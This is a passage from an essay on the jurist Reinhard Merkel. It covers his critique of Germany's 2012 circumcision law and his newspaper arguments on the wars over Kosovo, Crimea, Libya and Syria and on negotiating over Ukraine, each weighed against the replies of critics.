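2. The boy receives professional pain treatment.
3. The operation meets professional medical standards.
4. The boy has a right of refusal that depends on his stage of development.

Parliament passed the law on 12 December 2012 as section 1631d of the Civil Code. It lets parents consent to a medically unnecessary circumcision if their son cannot yet judge the matter himself and the operation follows medical standards. The permission does not apply if the circumcision, in view of its purpose, endangers the child's welfare. In the first six months after birth, a person chosen by a religious community may operate without being a doctor if they have comparable training for the task. The law does not mention Judaism or Islam, and it does not expressly give the boy a right to refuse.

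### "After Cologne"

In *After Cologne*, Merkel and Putzke (2013) rejected the new law. Holm Putzke, a criminal lawyer at Passau, had argued in 2008 that parents cannot validly consent to such circumcisions.

Merkel and Putzke answer the argument from state neutrality with an American case. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed parents from the Amish, a traditional Christian community, to take their children out of school two years early. Merkel and Putzke find this ethically questionable but accept that the law gives parents wide freedom to shape a child's mind, because nobody can say exactly which upbringing is best or wants the state to manage family life. They argue that the body is different because the child's skin marks a clear boundary.

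Merkel and Putzke test whether a pious and loving purpose makes a difference by imagining a Christian sect that gives every newborn four strokes of a whip on its first Good Friday, so that it shares in Christ's suffering. The parents mean well, nobody intends to humiliate the child, and the child will not remember it. The law would still forbid it. The example is a good reply to anyone who relies only on the absence of humiliation. It does not show that parents may never allow a child's skin to be broken, and Merkel and Putzke do not claim this. They accept that the law does not concern itself with trifles, and that parents may have a child's protruding ears corrected to spare it ridicule. The dispute therefore still depends on how much harm circumcision does and how much belonging to a community is worth.

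Merkel and Putzke also see more room for religious change than Latasch did. The Qur'an does not mention circumcision, and Islam sets no fixed age for it. In Judaism, they write, a much smaller cut was enough until about 100 AD, when rabbis introduced the removal of the whole foreskin. Latasch had told the Council that there was no such thing as a partial circumcision. Merkel and Putzke admit that they are not competent to judge rabbinic debates, and a secular court would be no better able to settle them.

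Merkel and Putzke criticise the new law on two further points. It requires effective pain relief but lets people operate who are not legally allowed to give a proper anaesthetic. According to the law's explanatory notes, ointments and suppositories are common in Jewish circumcisions. Merkel and Putzke cite a 2012 review by two Australian anaesthetists who found the usual cream insufficient. A doctor could inject an anaesthetic before the circumciser cuts, but the law does not require this.

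Merkel and Putzke also criticise the explanatory notes for excluding circumcisions done for purely aesthetic reasons or to discourage masturbation. They argue that the boy suffers the same injury regardless of what his parents intend. A stepfather who takes a boy to the dentist because he enjoys the boy's fear does him no wrong if the boy needs the treatment. Likewise, circumcision is either compatible with a child's welfare or not, whatever the motive. Höfling could answer that the state defers to parents only when they have a serious idea of upbringing. Even so, parents with bad motives can claim a religious or hygienic one, and nobody can check.

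The article departs from the standards that Merkel had supported in the Council. Those standards accept the parents' consent for a boy too young to object, while Merkel and Putzke want to allow religious circumcision only for people who can consent for themselves. On pain relief, the article agrees with the standards and demands that the law take them seriously. Merkel's view of the existing law had not changed either. He had already called infant circumcision unlawful in August 2012, but he was then proposing conditions for a law that he expected parliament to pass anyway. In the article he rejected the legal permission itself.

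Instead, he and Putzke would accept an exemption from punishment, at least for the near future, because they think branding devout parents as criminals is excessive. The circumcision would remain unlawful, and the parents could still be liable to their son under civil law. An outsider might even claim a right to stop the ceremony by force, unless the law ruled that out, as it does for abortion. Merkel had taken that rule as a sign that the law does not really treat abortion as unlawful, despite its wording.

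## Crimea and the use of force: international law in the newspapers

German criminal law lets an outsider use force to protect someone from an unlawful attack. Lawyers call this *Nothilfe*, the defence of others. Someone who stopped a circumcision by force might claim this right. In 1999 Merkel applied the idea to war in *Die Zeit*, the weekly where he had once been an editor. His later articles on war appeared mostly in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), a national daily. He wrote them as a criminal lawyer, and many specialists in international law disagreed with him, but he reached readers who don't read law journals.

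### From Kant to Kosovo

Merkel had first dealt with war through Kant, in the collection on *Perpetual Peace* that he edited with Wittmann. It came out in 1996, though lists of his work sometimes give 1991. Kant wanted free states to form a federation under common rules, and he forbade any state to interfere by force in another's constitution and government. He also mocked the great international lawyers of his day as "sorry comforters", because rulers quoted them to justify wars but never gave up a war on their advice. Merkel used the phrase as the title of his own chapter on Kant and the idea of an international criminal court.

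On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling Albanians in Kosovo. The UN Security Council had not authorised the bombing, and German forces took part in their first combat mission since 1945. In *Bestiality and humanity*, an essay for *Die Zeit*, Habermas (1999) cautiously defended the war. He argued that international law was turning into a law of world citizens, and that NATO was acting as if that law already had working institutions.

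Merkel answered two weeks later with "Das Elend der Beschützten" ("The misery of the protected"). He included a revised version, with a long postscript replying to critics, in his *Der Kosovo-Krieg und das Völkerrecht* (2000), a paperback collection of essays on the war. GSoA, a Swiss group that campaigns to abolish the army, has published a detailed account of the exchange.

Merkel wrote that the war broke international law and also destroyed the conditions for having such law at all. But he held that a state loses part of its sovereign claim to be left alone when it no longer protects its people's basic rights. In his view, outsiders may then defend the victims even if most states object, but only within strict limits, because this is an exception to the ban on force.

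Merkel thought NATO had broken two of these limits. The first rules out force that cannot stop the attack, because such force is never necessary. Bombing from the air could not protect villagers from soldiers on the ground, and anyone could have predicted that Serbia would respond by driving out more Albanians. As the weeks passed, NATO's supporters increasingly defended the bombing as a punishment for the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, but Merkel followed Kant in rejecting wars of punishment. Under the second limit, helpers who cannot place the burden of a rescue on the attacker must bear it themselves, and may not pass it on to innocent third parties. NATO kept its pilots safe at high altitude while Serbian civilians died. At most, Merkel would have accepted volunteer ground troops who went directly to help the persecuted Albanians.

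Both limits come from criminal law. A passer-by may hit a mugger to save the victim, but may not throw a bystander in the mugger's way. The Serbian civilians are in the same position as the passengers in the hijacked aircraft. Applied strictly, the rule against harming bystanders would forbid almost any war, since ground troops kill bystanders too. But the laws of war allow some unintended civilian deaths if they are not excessive compared with the military gain.

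Merkel had appealed to Article 51 of the UN Charter. One objection was that it allows states to help another state under attack, and Serbia had not asked NATO for help. He replied in the postscript that international law now recognises that ethnic groups and even individuals have rights, so they too can be defended. GSoA found this plausible but saw no answer to the danger that powerful states would use such a right as a pretext.

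Merkel had written that killing or expelling a single family cannot justify an invasion, because the violations must reach a minimum scale. The philosopher Véronique Zanetti countered that anyone who selects victims by number is no longer applying the law, which must treat people equally. GSoA says that Merkel owed her an answer, but his own rule about the harm a war causes suggests one. The single family has the same right to help as a whole people, but a war to save it would almost certainly kill more innocent people than it rescued.

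Merkel's position was therefore more permissive than that of Hermann Weber, an international lawyer at Hamburg, who rejected the war simply because the Security Council had not approved it. Merkel did not consider approval necessary, and in 2011 he argued that it was not sufficient either.

### Why Merkel would not say "annexation"

In late February 2014, after mass protests in Kyiv had ended Viktor Yanukovych's presidency of Ukraine, pro-Russian forces seized power in Simferopol, the Crimean capital. Russian troops backed them, as *Der Anschluss der Krim an Russland aus völkerrechtlicher Sicht* (Luchterhandt, 2014) recounts. Crimea's parliament resolved to join Russia on 6 March and declared independence on 11 March. A referendum followed on 16 March. According to *Das Völkerrecht der Gebietsreferenden* (Peters, 2014), voters could choose to join Russia or to restore a 1992 Crimean constitution,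 but could not choose full independence or the status quo. Officially, an overwhelming majority chose Russia, which recognised Crimea as a state the next day. By 20 March the Russian parliament had approved the treaty that made Crimea part of Russia.

Merkel's article "Kühle Ironie der Geschichte" ("The cool irony of history") appeared in the FAZ in early April. It begins with a series of questions, each of which he answers with no. He writes that Russia did not annex Crimea, and that the referendum and the separation from Ukraine did not violate international law. He says they were still unlawful, because they violated the Ukrainian constitution.

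Everything depends on the difference between two words. Secession is the separation of a territory from a state by an act of the territory itself. Annexation is the forcible taking and incorporation of another state's territory. Merkel argued that Crimea had seceded and then asked to join Russia, and that Russia had said yes. His argument runs as follows:

1. International law gives the people of a region no general right to secede, but does not forbid it either. It leaves the matter to the law of the state concerned. Merkel cited the International Court of Justice, which advised in 2010 that Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia had not violated international law.
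2. Ukraine's constitution forbade the secession, but it did not bind Russia.
3. Russia did act unlawfully. It had leased bases in Crimea, and its troops had no right to operate outside them or to threaten Ukrainian forces.
4. That threat was aimed at Ukrainian soldiers, whom Russian troops shut up in their barracks, and not at the voters. It stopped Ukraine from preventing the referendum but did not determine the result.
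5. Russia therefore accepted a territory that others offered it. Even if the offer was unlawful and the whole transaction void, accepting is not the same as taking.

Merkel also thought that Russia had recognised Crimea far too quickly, since a breakaway territory must first establish itself as a state. But the United States, Britain and France had recognised Kosovo one day after it declared independence in February 2008, and Germany followed two days later. Russia protested at the time, and the irony in Merkel's title is that the West was now protesting over Crimea.

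Merkel had a practical reason for being strict about the word "annexation". An annexation normally involves an armed attack, which entitles the victim and its allies to go to war without the Security Council's approval. He feared that politicians who used the word loosely were unknowingly claiming a right to fight Russia.

### The international lawyers' answer

Most international lawyers outside Russia rejected this analysis. The Max-Planck-Gesellschaft (2015) reports almost unanimous agreement in the West that Crimea did not meet the narrow conditions under which international law tolerates secession. On 27 March 2014 the UN General Assembly had affirmed Ukraine's borders and declared the referendum invalid, by 100 votes to 11 with 58 abstentions.

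Peters, a director at the Max Planck Institute for international law in Heidelberg, disputes the first step of Merkel's argument. She argues that international law now requires a free and fair vote for any transfer of territory. States have relied on referendums since the First World War, including when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Many of those votes had no basis in domestic law, which she takes as a sign that international law governs them. Crimea's referendum did not meet the requirement, because the organisers had ten days to prepare it, the ballot left out the status quo, and Russian troops controlled the peninsula. Peters calls it a *comédie plébiscitaire*, staged to make a military occupation and the annexation that followed look legitimate.

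Merkel could reply that a bad referendum does not amount to a conquest, and that most Crimeans did want to leave. Earlier votes give him some support. In January 1991, 93 per cent of those who voted wanted Crimea to be an autonomous republic again, on a turnout of about 80 per cent. In 1994, according to a spokesman for Crimea's president, about 80 per cent wanted relations with Ukraine to be based on treaties. In December 1991, however, 54 per cent of Crimean voters had backed an independent Ukraine. None of these votes asked about joining Russia, so they are better evidence that Crimeans wanted distance from Kyiv than that they wanted to be ruled by Moscow.

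A few scholars were closer to Merkel or went further than he did. Geistlinger's *Der Beitritt der Republik Krim zur Russländischen Föderation* (2014) treats the accession as a legitimate exercise of self-determination and the end of a process that began when the Soviet Union collapsed. Norman Paech, a retired Hamburg professor of public law writing for Infosperber (2019), infers from the turnout and the result that the troops did not disturb the vote. That inference is weak because official figures from an unobserved vote cannot show that it was free.

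Merkel and his critics agree that Russia used its troops unlawfully, but disagree about whether this affects the legality of what the Crimeans did under the troops' protection. In February 2015 the German government told parliament that the secession and the annexation were both illegal because the illegal use of force had made the secession possible, according to *Legal consequences of Germany's non-recognition of the Russian annexation of Crimea* (German Practice in International Law, 2021). The Kosovo opinion also supports this view, because the judges noted that the Security Council had condemned some earlier declarations of independence for their connection with unlawful force. The opinion therefore supports Merkel less than he suggested.

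Merkel had anticipated this objection and answered it with his fourth step, that the troops threatened only Ukrainian soldiers. But the Crimeans who made the offer to Russia were also subject to Russian force. On 27 February armed men had occupied the parliament building in Simferopol, and the deputies inside replaced the regional government. In a television film of March 2015, Vladimir Putin said that at the end of a meeting on the night of 22 February, before any of this happened, he had told his officials to start work on returning Crimea to Russia. Merkel could not have known that when he wrote, but it seriously weakens the claim that Russia merely accepted an offer.

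His distinction would be doubtful even without it. A man who holds back a car's owner while the owner's son hands over the keys has accepted the car from the son, but he has also taken it from the owner. In Crimea, Ukraine was in the owner's position, and Russian troops held it back.

The choice of word matters less for recognition than for war. A few days before Merkel's article, the FAZ's *Pflicht zum Ärgern* (2014) explained that since the 1930s states have had a duty not to recognise situations created by force. The League of Nations had called for this after Japan set up a puppet state in northern China. Talmon (2015), an international lawyer at Bonn, adds that the duty applies automatically, even to states that want no economic sanctions against Russia. If unlawful force made Crimea's secession possible, other states must not recognise the result, whichever word they use.

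Merkel was right that "annexation" is a serious charge with serious consequences, but Ukraine's right to defend itself depended on whether Russia had attacked it, not on whether that word was used. Under a 1974 UN definition, a state commits aggression if it uses troops stationed in another country in ways that breach the agreement allowing them to be there. Merkel himself accused Russia of something close to this.

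### Libya and Syria

Three years before the Crimea article, Merkel had condemned a war that the Security Council had approved. In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's army was advancing on Benghazi, the centre of an armed uprising in Libya. The Council authorised all necessary measures to protect civilians, short of an occupation. Germany abstained from the vote. American, British and French forces began an air campaign on 19 March.

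Merkel argued in the FAZ three days later that the intervention was illegitimate despite the Council's vote. In his view, outsiders may wage war to stop genocide or comparable mass crimes, but he saw no good evidence that Gaddafi was committing them. Gaddafi was a despot fighting armed rebels, and the air campaign helped one side win a civil war. Merkel considered it legally and ethically wrong for outsiders to overthrow a dictator in the name of democracy.

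The international lawyer Christian Tomuschat answered Merkel in the same newspaper the next day. Gaddafi had threatened Benghazi with bloody revenge, and Tomuschat thought the Council could act on such a threat. This is a strong reply, because a rule that forbids intervention until a massacre has begun does little to protect the victims. But Merkel was right about where the campaign was heading. In 2016 a committee of the British House of Commons found that the government had failed to establish how real the threat to civilians was, and that a limited operation to protect them had drifted into regime change.

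In August 2013 he turned to Syria, where the war had by then killed about 100,000 people. He said Western governments bore grave guilt for encouraging and supporting an armed rebellion without sending their own soldiers. He considered this the most shameful way to overthrow a government, because it left all the killing and dying to Syrians. He also asked when rebels may start a civil war. People may risk their own lives for freedom, but an uprising also costs the lives of neighbours who never agreed to it. Merkel thought that only extreme oppression could justify imposing that on them, and he doubted that oppression in Syria before the war had been that extreme.

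Supporters of the opposition pointed out that the uprising began with largely peaceful demonstrations and that Bashar al-Assad's forces shot at the demonstrators. Many Syrians took up arms because the state was already killing them. Merkel's standard would also give the most protection to the most ruthless rulers, because a ruler who shells whole districts makes rebellion more harmful for everyone and so, by Merkel's reasoning, harder to justify. Merkel can answer that the ruler's guilt gives the rebels no right over their neighbours' lives. That is true, but it leaves people under such a ruler very little they may do.

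### Negotiating over Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a clearer case, and Merkel did not dispute that Ukraine could defend itself. In April 2022 he was among the first to sign an open letter to Chancellor Olaf Scholz, published in the magazine *Emma*. The signatories urged Scholz not to send Ukraine heavy weapons. They argued that Germany might be drawn into a war that could turn nuclear, and that even justified resistance can at some point cause suffering out of all proportion to its aim. They denied that the Ukrainian government alone should judge whether the suffering was disproportionate.

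The former Green politician Ralf Fücks initiated a counter-letter, which appeared in *Die Zeit* within days. Its signatories also wanted a negotiated peace, but argued that Ukraine would have to submit to Russia's terms unless other countries strengthened its defences first.

Merkel developed his position in the FAZ in December 2022, in an article titled "Negotiating does not mean capitulating". He argued that a state entitled to fight must still ask whether the next year of fighting justifies the deaths it will cause. Because a government makes that decision for conscripts and children as well as volunteers, it owes them a serious attempt to end the war. He had made the same argument about the Syrian rebels, and here he applied it to an elected government resisting an invasion.

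The argument is weaker for Ukraine than for Syria. The Syrian rebels had no mandate from their neighbours, whereas Ukrainians had elected their government, and polls in 2022 showed that most of them wanted to fight on. Talks also depend on what the other side will accept. In September 2022 Russia held votes in four Ukrainian regions that its army only partly controlled, then declared all four Russian. Its army had invaded before the votes, so this was annexation even by Merkel's distinction between taking and accepting. Russia then demanded that Ukraine recognise the annexation as a condition of peace.
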